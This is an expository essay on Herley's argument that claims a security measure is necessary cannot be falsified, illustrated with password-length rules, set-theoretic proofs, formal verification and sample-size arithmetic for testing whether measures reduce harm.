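# The Unfalsifiability of Claims That a Security Measure Is Necessary

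## What it means to say a security measure is needed

A security measure is anything people do to prevent harm by a deliberate attacker, such as a password rule, an airport checkpoint or a filter on what an AI model will answer. People who recommend such a measure usually say that it is needed. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) argued that no observation can ever show this kind of claim to be wrong, although a single successful attack is enough to show that a defence was too weak. His argument is about computer security and borrows from the philosophy of science, but it is relevant to any field where people must decide how much protection is enough, as developers of AI models now must.

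### A password of six characters

Suppose a bank lets customers log in with six-character passwords, and a consultant says that six characters are too few. The bank replies that it has had the rule for ten years and that nobody has lost money to a guessed password. The consultant replies that nobody has lost money *yet*. Another ten years without a theft would not settle the disagreement, because the consultant never said when the theft would come. Herley uses nearly this example, and mentions that he had used a six-letter, all-lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. By his own argument, this does not prove that six letters are enough.

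Institutions differ widely in how strong they require passwords to be. *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) scored the password rules of 75 websites by the weakest password each allowed. The score, in bits, is the minimum length multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of characters to choose from, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords. The brokerage Fidelity, which then managed $1.4 trillion, required at least six digits, which is 6 × log₂ 10, or 19.9 bits, and allows a million possibilities. Bank of America, with $2.2 trillion, required 41.0 bits, about two million times as many possibilities, and the median government site required 47.6.

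Florêncio and Herley explain why the record of thefts is nearly useless for finding out who was right. A site whose rule is strong enough to keep guessers out cannot tell how much weaker the rule could be and still work. A site should also store passwords only in scrambled ("hashed") form, so it cannot check whether the customers who lose their accounts had weaker passwords than the rest. When a customer loses an account, the site often cannot tell whether the thief guessed the password, tricked the customer into typing it on a fake page (phishing) or recorded the keystrokes with malicious software. A longer password does not protect against phishing or keystroke recording.

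A clean record at a lax site is just as hard to interpret, because the password may have had little to do with it. If a site locks an account for 24 hours after three wrong attempts, an attacker can make about 110,000 guesses in a hundred years, or about a ninth of the possible six-digit codes. Fraud detection may catch attacks that the lockout misses. Florêncio and Herley concluded that much of the extra password strength required by strict sites was superfluous, because Amazon, PayPal and Fidelity had at least as much to protect and managed with less. That inference is sensible, but they had no count of thefts by guessing at either kind of site. A defender of the strict rule can accept all their data and still say that the lax sites will eventually suffer such thefts.

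Current official advice is far stricter than Fidelity's rule was. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, require at least 15 characters where the password is the only check, and at least eight where there is also a second factor, such as a code from a phone. NIST also notes that the minimum depends on the threat model, meaning the attacks that the defender expects. For example, six random lowercase letters allow about 309 million combinations. A thief limited to three tries a day would need some 280,000 years to try them all. A thief who has stolen the file of hashed passwords, and can test billions a second, needs less than one second, unless the site chose a deliberately slow hashing method. So the dispute over six characters is partly about whether somebody will steal the file, and ten years without such a theft do not settle that either.

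### Attackers and accidents

Engineers who guard against accidents also have to reason about things that have not happened. Safety usually means protection from unintended harm, while security means protection from intentional harm, a distinction that *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies to AI systems. Intent matters here because it changes what we can conclude from a period without incidents.

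Security differs from bridge design because burglars respond to locks, while the wind a bridge designer measures does not respond to the design. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes this difference in terms of three quantities that risk analysts estimate: threat, vulnerability and consequences. With a thinking adversary, the three depend on one another. If a government fortifies one building, an attacker may pick another, so reducing the vulnerability also changes the threat. A lack of data on rare events is not unique to security. The same review discusses a natural disaster that could stop water transfers to Los Angeles for nine months, for which history also offers no adequate data.

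A system may therefore go unharmed because its defences work, because nobody has found the hole in them, or because attackers have an easier way to get the same money. Florêncio and Herley's phishing figures for 2009 suggest that attackers' preferences matter. PayPal was the target of 32,205 phishing sites, more than any other company they looked at, while Fidelity did not make the list at all. They presume that money is much easier to get out of a hijacked PayPal account. If so, Fidelity's customers were spared some attacks because thieves had easier targets, and that could change even if Fidelity's own security stayed the same.

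### Necessary, sufficient or merely better

"Needed" is a loose word, and logic has stricter terms. A condition is *necessary* for a result if the result never comes about without it. Petrol is necessary for a petrol car to run, but it is not enough, since a car with a full tank will not start if its battery is flat. A condition is *sufficient* if it guarantees the result. Cutting a lamp's cord is sufficient to put the lamp out, but it is not necessary, since the lamp has a switch.

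Security measures are meant to prevent bad outcomes. Herley leaves open what counts as a bad outcome and assumes only that people recognise one when it happens. Someone who recommends passwords longer than six characters may be making one of several claims. A *necessity claim* is that everything without the measure is insecure, so every account with a shorter password will eventually suffer a bad outcome. A *sufficiency claim* is that everything with the measure is secure, at least against a named attack, so nobody will guess the longer passwords. An *improvement claim* is that longer passwords make accounts safer, even if some accounts with shorter ones never come to harm.

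These claims differ in what it takes to refute them. One successful attack refutes a sufficiency claim. For example, if a thief guesses a ten-character password, ten characters were not enough. An outcome test, which compares the harm suffered by people with and without the measure, can count against an improvement claim if the claim's proponent says beforehand what result would do so. To refute the necessity claim that a password must be long, someone would have to show that an account with a short password is secure now and always will be, which nobody can observe.

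It is easy to mistake a sufficient security measure for a necessary one. Herley discusses password re-use as an example in the slides for a 2016 talk, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*. A thief who learns a password at one site can try it at others, and some people who re-use passwords are harmed this way. Using a different password at every site is sufficient to prevent that attack. To conclude that everyone who re-uses a password will lose an account is a logical fallacy called denying the antecedent.

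Counterexamples can refute some necessity claims. Under the standard definition, information is secure only if it stays confidential, accurate and available on demand to authorised people. In *Defining Information Security*, Lundgren and Möller (2017) object to the availability requirement by pointing to time-locks, which protect their contents by keeping everyone out, including authorised people, until a set hour. Availability on demand is therefore not necessary for security. But this counterexample refutes a claim about what the word "secure" means, and we can accept it without knowing whether a thief will one day get past the lock.

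Herley is concerned with claims about what will happen, not with definitions. A bank can define "secure" to require a password longer than six characters. Any shorter password is then insecure by definition, but the bank still doesn't know which customers will lose money.

### Popper's criterion

Herley takes his standard from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who introduced it in his 1934 book *Logik der Forschung*. A statement is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it, so a statement can be both true and falsifiable. The stock example is "all swans are white", which a single black swan would refute but no number of white swans could prove. Europeans who believed it had to give it up around 1697, when Dutch sailors saw black swans in Australia.

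One breach would prove the claim "someone will breach this system some day", but no number of days without a breach can refute it, because the claim sets no deadline and a breach could still come later. By contrast, "someone will breach this system before the end of next year" would be falsified if no breach happened by then.

A claim that a security measure is necessary can look like the claim that every swan is white, because it can mean that every system without the measure will eventually be breached. A counterexample would be a system without the measure that is never breached, but no one can observe this, because a system that has not been breached yet could still be breached later.

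Popper meant his criterion to separate science from everything else, a use that philosophers have disputed. Herley doesn't take a side in that debate. He quotes Popper's remark that irrefutability is "not a virtue of a theory (as people often think) but a vice", but his own interest in falsifiability is practical. In a 2017 interview with the engineering society IEEE, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, he described it as a way of staying open to feedback. Physicists believe Newton's laws, he said, but can easily describe an experiment that would count against them. The claim that a secure password must have eight characters, with capitals and symbols, can't be contradicted even if it is bad advice. On Herley's account, much password advice was bad, and the profession took decades to find out.

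### Herley's paper and its reception

Herley trained as an electrical engineer in Ireland and the United States and took his doctorate at Columbia University. At Microsoft Research he worked on authentication, fraud and data analysis, and he had often checked what his colleagues took for granted. Besides the survey of password rules, he and Dinei Florêncio had written a paper on the poor methods behind published estimates of what cybercrime costs. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a general science journal, received his paper on unfalsifiability in September 2015 and approved it in April 2016. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, edited it. Herley presented the argument at USENIX Security that August as *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016).

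Herley concludes that security corrects its mistakes in only one direction. A new attack, or a merely imagined one, can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify removing one, so the list of measures only grows. He also concludes that if each measure rests on its own untestable assumptions, nobody has a systematic way to rank them. He asks whether it matters more that people not write their passwords down or that they change them regularly, and finds only opinions about which assumptions are more plausible. In a survey he cites, 231 security experts differed widely over the importance of the advice that users receive.

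Herley looked for the evidence behind the usual advice on passwords (make them long, never re-use them, change them often) and found no organisation that supported it with a testable claim or with data on outcomes. He accepts that the measures may have value but objects that nobody gets feedback on whether they do. He also points out that officials make the same kind of claim when they call mass surveillance or weakened encryption necessary to stop terrorism. He argues that people who accept unfalsifiable claims about passwords should be able to explain why they reject the officials' claims.

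The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier recommended the paper within days, but in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Schneier (2016) called its argument "both true and not true". He thought it held for ciphers, where the most anyone can report is that clever people have tried to break one and failed. He thought it also held for airports, where ordering passengers to take off their shoes is easier than arguing that they may keep them on. But he thought people could still estimate what measures cost and achieve, and compare them, even if the work is more art than science. Herley replied in the comments that he agreed and wanted more such work. He worried that somebody can always dismiss a finding of no benefit by saying that the measure is necessary against "a sufficiently motivated attacker".

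Another reader objected that security does have provable results, since some programming languages guarantee the absence of buffer overflows, a common kind of flaw. Adam Shostack, who has written a book on threat modelling, answered that this guarantee is falsifiable, whereas "no programming language is secure" is not. Herley agreed, and wrote that one can prove a program has a certain property and still have no way of checking the belief that every program needs it. A mistaken belief that the property is necessary may do little harm if it has to be verified only once, but does a lot more if two billion users have to do something because of it.

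## Why observation cannot refute a claim of necessity

The claim that every password needs some feature is a claim about a set of passwords, and Herley derives his result using little more than sets. The derivation takes a few lines. It is harder to say what it assumes, and whether someone who still wants to call a measure necessary can avoid its conclusion.

### The proof

Let x be whatever protects something valuable. Here x is a password that protects a bank account, though it could also be the software on a computer. Herley defines Y as the set of every x that will prevent bad outcomes. All other passwords are in not-Y, and their owners will sooner or later be harmed. This definition doesn't require a theory of what makes a password good. Nobody even has to know the password to see that an account has been emptied.

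Now let X be the set of passwords with the recommended feature, which for the consultant in the bank example is having more than six characters. If the feature is necessary, every password that will hold is one of the long ones:

Y ⊆ X

This is the same as claiming that everything outside X is also outside Y:

not-X ⊆ not-Y

The claim that a password must have more than six characters means that everyone with a shorter one will come to harm. To refute it, a sceptic has to find a password of six characters or fewer that will hold. The sceptic can easily check a password's length, but it is hard to show that the password will hold in the future.

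Herley's Claim 1 is that observation can verify a prediction that something will happen, but cannot falsify it unless the prediction specifies a time interval. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of "unicorns exist", which nobody can definitively show to be false, because a unicorn not seen in one place might be somewhere else. Similarly, an event that a consultant predicts without a deadline might still happen later.

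So nobody ever observes that a password is in Y. People do observe that passwords are in not-Y, because a password stays there permanently once a thief has guessed it. Herley calls a set *untestable* if we can never observe that something is a member of it, which makes Y untestable and not-Y testable.

It follows that no possible observation can falsify a claim that some condition is necessary for membership of an untestable set (Claim 2). A refutation would have to exhibit something in Y ∩ not-X, but nobody can observe that anything is in Y. This holds for any definition of security under which being secure rules out certain future events without setting a date. In his interview with the IEEE, Herley imagines the owner of a computer who says that the best people in the field have called it impenetrable. If Herley answers that it is insecure, the owner can point to no observation that proves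 Herley wrong.

Herley's own six-letter password certainly lacks the supposedly necessary measure (not-X), but its fifteen years without incident show only that nobody has yet seen it to be insecure (not-Y), not that it is secure (Y).

The consultant's claim is also hard to prove. If a bank had a thousand customers with short passwords and thieves robbed them all, that would prove the claim for those customers. But no number of thefts would prove it for short passwords in general, including those nobody has chosen yet.

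### Assuming a member of Y

Since nobody can observe a member of Y, a sceptic might try assuming one. Herley considers random passwords of more than forty characters. Suppose everybody agrees that no thief will ever guess one. That is a deduction from an assumption about attackers' limits, not an observation, but it might still be useful in an argument.

A safe password of 41 random letters can't refute the consultant's claim that passwords must have more than six characters, because it meets that requirement and so is inside X. But anyone who accepts that this password is safe must reject the claim that every password needs a punctuation mark, since it has none. Herley covers this case in half a sentence, saying that the claimed necessary condition is then "impossible", but it deserves more attention. People who agree that something is *enough* can use that agreement to rule out requirements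 that it doesn't meet.

A commenter on Schneier's blog post about Herley's paper wrote that you can justify dropping a countermeasure by setting up an alternative system that covers everything the old one did, perhaps at lower cost. This doesn't contradict Claim 2, which is only about observations. Someone who insists on punctuation can still reject the assumption that 41 random letters are safe, but he is then in the awkward position of doubting something that a single successful guess could refute and that no guess has refuted. The claim that nothing can ever justify dropping a measure is therefore too strong unless it is limited to observations, as Herley's formal statement is.

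### How "enough" turns into "needed"

A sufficiency claim reverses the inclusion. If long passwords are sufficient, then X ⊆ Y, and a refutation needs a member of X ∩ not-Y, that is, a long password whose owner came to harm. Both the password's length and the harm are observable, so one theft from such an owner is enough to refute the claim.

This depends on Herley's assumption that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. Missing money is enough to refute a claim about all harm to the account. But if the bank claims only that long passwords stop *guessing*, somebody has to establish that the thief guessed the password. Florêncio and Herley found that sites often can't tell guessing from phishing, so a bank can defend its rule by blaming every theft on phishing. If victims never notice the harm, as when a spy reads somebody's mail and leaves no trace, the sufficiency claim becomes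 as hard to refute as the necessity claim. Herley accepts this, writing that without recognisable harm, all statements about outcomes are unfalsifiable.

Suppose the harm is plain, the claim that the measure is sufficient has survived many attacks, and someone then claims that the measure is also necessary. Claim 3 is that no possible observation can falsify this new claim. It adds nothing logically to Claim 2, which already covers necessity claims of any origin, but it is worth stating because it describes how people go wrong.

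We can grant that forty-character passwords are sufficient to protect against guessing. Claiming that they are also necessary means claiming that thieves will eventually guess every shorter password, including one of 39 random characters. Nobody would believe this, yet refuting it by observation would require identifying a shorter password that no thief will ever guess. Observation doesn't prevent the shift from sufficiency to necessity either, because a theft from someone with a short password is consistent with both claims. Herley calls this shift "an extremely easy upgrade path". In ordinary English, the change can be as small as going from "a long password will protect you from guessing" to "you need a long password to be protected from guessing".

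A single such claim need not cause harm. But when people treat many sufficient measures as necessary, they can end up with rules that nobody could follow all at once.

### Security as a list of goals

Perhaps the trouble lies in defining security by the future. A bank could instead write down what it wants: passwords of at least eight characters, a lock after three wrong attempts, no password stored in readable form. Call the systems that meet the first goal X₁, those that meet the second X₂, and so on. The secure systems are then the ones that meet every goal:

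Y_g = X₁ ∩ X₂ ∩ X₃ ∩ …

An auditor can check whether a system belongs to Y_g, the set of systems that meet the goals, so claims about what membership requires can be refuted. For example, one system that meets the goals without a particular product refutes the claim that no system can meet them without it.

The customers, however, wanted their money to be safe, and that is still Y. The claim that meeting the goals is sufficient, Y_g ⊆ Y, fails whenever an attacker does something that the goals don't cover. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, describes a goal that nobody thought to write down. In 2018 Google released a version of Android with a tool for cropping pictures. In 2023 researchers found that the tool marked the unwanted part as cropped but left its data in the file, so anyone who had cropped the sensitive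 part out of a picture of a credit card might still have sent it. It now seems obvious that cropping should delete the cropped data, but Böhme counts this among the properties that people recognise as security requirements only after something has gone wrong.

After a discovery like that, people add a goal to the list. Herley points out that if security meant only meeting the goals, a system that met them all and still failed its users would be secure, and there would be no reason to change anything. By adding the goal, people admit that they wanted Y all along.

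Observation also cannot refute the claim that the goals are *necessary* for avoiding harm. This claim means Y ⊆ Y_g, so refuting it requires showing that some system misses one of the goals and will never come to harm. In the short password example, the bank can verify that Herley's password breaks its eight-character rule, but not that the password will never be compromised.

### Security as what cannot happen

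Many people in computer security would say that Herley has picked the wrong set. On this view, a password is bad if somebody could guess it, even if nobody does. The computer scientist Fred Schneider wrote that a secure system must defend against all possible attacks, "including those unknown to the defender". Herley asks in his slides whether this sentence is a definition or a claim. In the paper he concludes that it must be a definition, since as a claim it is plainly unfalsifiable.

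Taken as a definition, it gives a set K of systems for which bad outcomes cannot happen. Those outcomes therefore will not happen, so K ⊆ Y, and nobody has to test whether membership of K is enough to avoid harm. This is an advantage over a list of goals, but it doesn't help with necessity. A claim that something is necessary for Y draws a boundary around Y. K lies inside Y, so knowing K doesn't show where that boundary is.

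The gap closes if K and Y are the same set, meaning everything that can go wrong will. Herley finds this assumption in a popular textbook by Charles and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger, which says attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". The usual justification is that computer attacks, unlike burglaries, cost almost nothing, so somebody is bound to try them all. This is somewhat persuasive for automated attacks that sweep the whole internet. But "can and will" is still a prediction with no date, so Claim 1 applies to it. Somebody with enough attempts could have found Herley's six letters, and although nobody did in fifteen years, a believer in "can and will" can still say that somebody eventually will.

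Weakening the claim from "will" to "can" creates a different problem, because the claim becomes a tautology. In his slides, Herley classifies "if you don't do X, a bad outcome can occur" as a tautology for every X, since it means only that whatever X would have made impossible remains possible. For example, it is true that if you don't change your password every hour, a thief who learns it can use it for more than an hour, but the same argument supports changing it every minute equally well.

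Observation also cannot establish what is in K, because nobody can observe that a thing is impossible. It therefore cannot refute claims about what is necessary for K, just as it cannot refute claims about what is necessary for Y. Knowing that something cannot happen requires a proof.

### Formal proof

Mathematicians and computer scientists do prove such things. One well-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small innermost part of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof. In 2013 the team proved that seL4 keeps information confidential according to a stated policy. Böhme recounts that the Spectre attack appeared four years later. Spectre exploits the way processors run instructions before it is clear that the program needs them. This leaves tiny differences in running time that depend on secret data, and an attacker can measure them to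 work out the secret.

Spectre could work without a mistake in the proof, because the proof was about a model that left out timing. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, describe the same thing happening repeatedly with communication protocols. Expert committees would study a protocol for years and agree that it was secure, only for it to prove insecure in use. In most cases the proofs of security and insecurity were both logically sound, but they were about different things. The attacker exploited something that the model had left out.

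Observation can at least refute a claim of sufficiency. Herley argues that proof cannot help with necessity even in principle, because a conclusion that Y lies inside some set has to come from a premise that already puts Y inside some set. He says that no collection of facts about sets that Y contains, overlaps or does not intersect can replace such a premise. He is wrong about the last kind, because if Y does not intersect the set of short passwords, then it lies inside the set of long ones. The slip is harmless, since a premise that Y does not intersect a set is itself a necessity claim and needs its own support.

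A definition can supply the missing premise, as when a bank defines "secure" to require a password longer than six characters. But without further assumptions, that definition doesn't imply that customers who comply will be better off on average, or that even one of them will be.

Otherwise the premise has to be an assumption about attackers, and Herley distinguishes two kinds that security proofs rely on. The first limits what an attacker can do, for instance by assuming that nobody can recover a password from its hashed form except by trying candidates one at a time. If such an assumption is wrong, a successful attack will sooner or later expose it. The second grants the attacker an ability, such as getting hold of the bank's file of hashed passwords. Nothing can show that he lacks this ability, because even if nobody steals the file for twenty years, someone could still steal it next week.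 People use the first kind of assumption to work out what is sufficient and the second to work out what is necessary, so the proofs that yield necessary conditions rest on premises that observation cannot refute.

Assume that a thief has the file and can test a billion candidate passwords a second for a year, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ in total. He could try all 3.7 × 10¹⁵ strings of eleven lowercase letters in six weeks, but the 9.5 × 10¹⁶ strings of twelve would take him three years. So a password made only of lowercase letters needs at least twelve of them to have any chance of surviving this thief. Herley's six letters would last about a third of a second. The only thing left to dispute is whether a thief with this file will ever attack this bank. Herley says that NIST's password guidance of 2006 had much the same structure. It set out assumptions under which certain measures become necessary,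 and none of the assumptions was falsifiable.

An unfalsifiable claim can still describe a real threat. Thieves do steal password files, and Herley mentions the steady stream of breaches at major institutions. Each breach confirms that some attackers can do this. No observation can refute the claim that one of them will do it to a given site, and a sensible bank may well decide to plan for it anyway.

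None of this makes formal proof pointless. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method that lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line, is secure provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Its users need only this proof of sufficiency, which Claim 2 does not affect. They don't need to believe that it is the *only* way to agree on a key. The seL4 case shows how easily sufficiency and necessity are confused. Böhme writes that, after Spectre, we know seL4 must also run in a time that doesn't depend on secrets if it is to guarantee confidentiality. This is right about a *guarantee*, since a measurable difference in timing reveals some information. But it would be another untestable claim if it were read as a prediction that every machine without the property will lose its secrets.

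### Putting a date on it

This argument depends on the claim having no end date, a condition Herley makes explicit by beginning Claim 1 with "Unless an interval is specified". He thinks a statement about protecting something must refer to the future to be of any interest. That seems right, but a statement about the future can still specify an end date.

Suppose the consultant predicts that thieves will guess every password of six characters or fewer within fifteen years. The relevant set is now the passwords that hold for fifteen years, and anyone who waits that long can see what is in it. Because the set is now testable, Claim 2 no longer applies, and one surviving password of that length is enough to refute the prediction. Herley's password is such a survivor, assuming he would have noticed a theft, so his anecdote refutes the dated claim even though it proved nothing against the open-ended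 one.

The date can also arise naturally, because people close bank accounts and throw away old phones. If a customer closes an account after twenty years with no money missing, her six-character password kept the money safe for as long as it was there. She has shown that one short password belonged in Y, at least where Y concerns that money. This is a weak point in Herley's premise that the desire to protect something extends into the future without limit, which suits some assets better than others. The wait ends when a current account is closed, but it hardly ends for a medical record, which can embarrass its subject for a lifetime, or for an encrypted message, which somebody who copies it today may be able to read in thirty years.

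Refuting the dated claim doesn't refute the undated one. "Everybody dies before the age of 150" implies that everybody dies, but somebody who reached 151 would refute only the version with the number in it. The consultant can likewise change fifteen years to twenty, or go back to saying "eventually". Both replies are logically consistent, though neither is attractive.

Someone might claim that long passwords are necessary because thieves will eventually rob every bank customer with a short one. If he sets no deadline, nothing that happens or fails to happen at any bank can count against the claim. If he adds a date and keeps the word "every", the claim is almost certainly false, because one customer with a short password who hasn't been robbed by then refutes it. He could instead add a date and drop "every", claiming that over the next five years thieves will rob a larger share of customers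 with short passwords than of customers with long ones, or at least one in a thousand customers with short passwords. That is a respectable statistical claim, but it is no longer a claim that long passwords are necessary.

A practitioner might object that nobody ever meant "every", so Herley has refuted a view that nobody holds. The objection has some merit, since few security managers would predict a theft from every short password. But the rules they write say "must", and the weaker reading tends to come without the numbers that would make it testable. Herley suggests a template for checking such claims, "if (condition) and you don't do X, then (consequence)". When the consequence is "you are not secure", no condition can make the sentence falsifiable. When the condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", nobody can show that it was met, because any attacker who didn't attack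 can be described as not motivated enough. Some organisations avoid the template altogether. The US government's computer emergency team called its password advice "tips", and OWASP, a non-profit body concerned with the security of web software, called its own "best practices", terms that Herley says make no claim at all.

### Security as a matter of degree

Several readers of Schneier's post about Herley's paper thought the problem came from treating security as all or nothing. One wrote that security is a spectrum, with clearly insecure things at one end and then a grey area where one has to ask "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?" That description is surely accurate, but whether it helps depends on what the spectrum measures.

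A scale of security could measure resistance to guessing. Eight characters chosen at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard allow about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ passwords, some 21 million times as many as six lowercase letters. Anybody can check with a cracking tool that the longer password takes more work to guess. Herley replies that this makes it more secure only if "secure" *means* hard to guess, and that it doesn't yet imply anything about what happens to the account. The same resistance to guessing can go with very different amounts of harm, depending on the attack. Against a thief who gets three tries a day at the login page, six random letters are already enough, so the extra factor of 21 million adds practically no protection. If the thief has stolen the password file and can make a billion guesses a second, the same factor raises the time needed to try every password from a third of a second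 to eleven weeks.

Alternatively, the scale could be harm itself, measured by how many people with each kind of password lose money in a year. The claim then becomes one about improvement, which can be tested statistically.

Rules also tend to bring the old problem back. A bank may accept that strength comes in degrees, but its login page must accept or reject each password, so the bank has to choose a minimum. Bank of America chose 41 bits. Anybody who says that 41 bits are *needed*, and that 40 would not have been enough, is again claiming that Y lies inside X. The reader's question about the neighbour and the NSA is more promising than the spectrum, because answering it requires naming an attacker. Once somebody has specified the attacker, the attacker's powers and the period, there is a claim to check.

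### Other open-ended predictions

The proof applies beyond security, to any event that people recognise when it happens and that has no deadline. Commenters on Schneier's post about Herley's work gave other examples. One old document can prove that an invention is not new, but nobody can be entirely sure that no such document exists. A portfolio manager may call an investment safe because its price hardly moves, without being able to tell whether it has a five per cent chance each year of becoming worthless. Another commenter said the argument still holds if you replace "security" with "safety" throughout.

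In computer science, a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as a program finishing its work, is called a *liveness* requirement. Nobody can show that a program violates it just by watching, since a program that has run for a week might finish in the next minute. If the program had to finish within an hour, a clock would be enough to catch a violation. The consultant's prediction that a theft will eventually happen has the same form as a liveness requirement.

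The comparison also helps with a confusion about what Herley proved. In the lecture *Uncertainty in security*, Dekker (2025), head of information security at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, says Herley showed that Y is "undecidable", and introduces the result with Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements of mathematics have no proof. In logic, a set is undecidable if no mechanical procedure can sort its members from its non-members in every case. The standard example is the set of programs that eventually finish. Herley claims only that nobody can observe membership in Y, and this claim does not depend on Gödel's theorem. The difference matters in practice. Although no procedure works for all programs, a mathematician can often read a particular program and prove that it will never finish, whereas a bank has no such text to read for the people who might attack it.

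The same logic applies outside security. In one of his slides, Herley tells the profession to stop invoking "security exceptionalism", because its members go wrong as other people do, through vague claims and jumping to conclusions. A dated, statistical claim avoids the problem, but it is harder to test in security. An airline that wants to know whether more hand-flying makes pilots safer could in principle assign crews at random and count the errors. But if a bank counts guessed passwords for five years and then relaxes its rule, thieves may read about the new rule and start guessing.

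## What an absence of attacks can show

Most people who recommend longer passwords would be content with the improvement claim, that a longer password makes an account safer. This looks easy to test, since a bank could compare theft rates between customers with long passwords and customers with short ones.

Herley writes the claim as Security(X) > Security(not-X), where X is the group that uses the measure and not-X is everyone else. Since security can't be measured directly, he compares outcomes, such as levels of fraud or the number of hijacked accounts. If the group with the measure does better, he counts the claim as established. This is a little generous, because customers who choose long passwords may also be warier of fake emails, and thieves who fail against one account may move on to an easier one, which widens the gap between the groups without preventing any thefts. The harder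 case is when the two groups fare about the same.

Company passwords may be such a case. Enterprises with strict rules about what passwords must contain appear to fare the same as enterprises without them, according to *Pushing on String*, an article about defending company networks against password guessing. A supporter of strict rules could still claim that they improve security, because Herley gives three reasons why equal outcomes may not refute such a claim.

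### Lifeboats, shoulder-surfing and rare attacks

In defence in depth, some security measures back up others, and a back-up makes no difference until the main defence fails. Herley compares such measures to lifeboats, which don't change a voyage unless the ship sinks. A strong password can be a back-up to the lockout, in which case it matters only once a thief has the file of hashed passwords.

Attackers also choose their methods, so a weakness may go unused while an easier one is available. Herley mentions shoulder-surfing, or watching somebody type a password. This may be far harder for a thief than guessing passwords or recording keystrokes, so a measure against it could prevent no thefts this year but still matter once the easier methods are blocked. The strict and lax enterprises might fare alike because thieves are phishing both.

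Finally, the attack may be too rare for a comparison to show a difference. Herley estimates that if one user in a million falls victim each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years.

These are all good reasons, and lifeboats are worth having, but the same reasons apply equally well to a measure that does nothing. A bank that nailed a horseshoe over every cash machine could say that the horseshoe was a second line of defence, that thieves currently preferred other methods, and that the study was too small. If equal outcomes never count against a measure, the claim that it improves security is as unfalsifiable as the claim that it is necessary for security. In statistical terms, nobody ever accepts the null hypothesis that the measure has no effect.

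### Saying when the difference should appear

Herley's repair is to make the person who recommends a measure say beforehand under what conditions it should make a visible difference. The claim then becomes

Outcome(X | condition) > Outcome(not-X | condition)

where the upright bar means "given". For lifeboats the condition is that the ship sinks. We would compare only passengers whose ships went down, and if those with lifeboats drowned as often as the rest, the lifeboats were no use. Their defender can't reply that the main defence held, because he has already agreed to look only at cases where it didn't.

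Herley says in his slides that people never did this for two familiar measures, choosing a strong password and masking. Masking means showing dots on the screen in place of the typed characters. In June 2009 Schneier agreed with a proposal to stop masking passwords, but after a week of furious argument on blogs, he wrote that he had probably been wrong. Herley asks why such a simple question should be so hard. Part of the answer is that the two sides had not agreed on when masking was supposed to help. It can only help if somebody is looking at the screen, so an experimenter could seat volunteers where a fellow passenger on a train would sit and count how many passwords they read with and without the dots.

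For strong passwords, the condition is usually an offline attack, in which a thief has the file of hashed passwords and can make a stated number of guesses. Such attacks are the justification for much of the effort that sites demand of users. But *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, by Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, found that they occur in much more limited circumstances than people generally believe, and in only a minority of the breaches that had recently been reported.

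A bank can test the offline claim without waiting for a theft by running a cracking tool on its own password file and comparing how many long and short passwords the tool recovers. Herley's objection to cracking tools has less force here. Because the claim assumes a thief has the file, the result is evidence of what would happen to accounts, to the extent that the tester's equipment and guesses resemble the thief's. The test doesn't show whether a thief will ever get the file.

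Herley calls his repair "a partial answer". A customer's gain from a measure depends on how much it helps when the condition holds and on how often the condition holds, and the repair makes only the first testable. Anyone who adds that thieves *will* steal this bank's file is again making an open-ended prediction, which no quiet period can falsify. But a quiet period might still provide statistical evidence about how often thieves steal such files.

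### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose an attack happens occasionally, and a bank or a large website can compare protected users with unprotected ones. Each year, a fraction r₁ of unprotected users and a smaller fraction r₂ of protected users fall victim. If we watch each group for T user-years (1,000 users for one year make 1,000 user-years, as do 500 users for two years), we expect r₁T victims in the unprotected group and r₂T in the protected group.

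The actual counts will vary by chance. When events are rare and independent, the variance of a count is equal to its expected value, so the difference between the two counts has an average of (r₁ − r₂)T and a standard deviation of √((r₁ + r₂)T). Testing at the 5% level means accepting a false alarm one time in twenty when the measure does nothing, and for that the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations. Having 80% power means detecting a real effect of the stated size four times out of five, and for that the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold. So we need

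(r₁ − r₂)T = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((r₁ + r₂)T)

and squaring both sides and solving for T gives

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

This is the standard formula in *Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates*, a page of tables from a handbook on field trials against tropical diseases.

If a measure halves a yearly risk of one in a million, then r₁ is 0.000001, r₂ is 0.0000005, and T is 7.84 × 6,000,000, or about 47 million user-years in each group. If it halves a yearly risk of 1%, T is 7.84 × 600, or about 4,700. The first test needs ten thousand times as many user-years because the risk is ten thousand times lower. Both tests need about 47 expected victims in the unprotected group and 23.5 in the protected one. The test depends on the number of victims, and when the base rate is low, a great many people have to be watched to find enough of them.

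A website with 100 million accounts could split them in half and finish the one-in-a-million trial in about a year. A bank with 100,000 customers would need 940 years. Herley's estimate of millions of users for several years is about right for a service between these sizes, since a trial with ten million users in each group would take 4.7 years.

The size of the effect matters nearly as much. A trial needs only 10.6 expected victims in the unprotected group to detect a measure that prevents 90% of attacks, but almost 1,500 to detect one that prevents 10%. At a risk of one in a million, that is about 1.5 billion user-years in each group. Someone who claims that a measure "improves security" without saying by how much can therefore dismiss any trial that finds no effect by saying the effect was too small for the trial to detect. To make an improvement claim falsifiable, the claimant has to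 name the size of the improvement as well as a condition.

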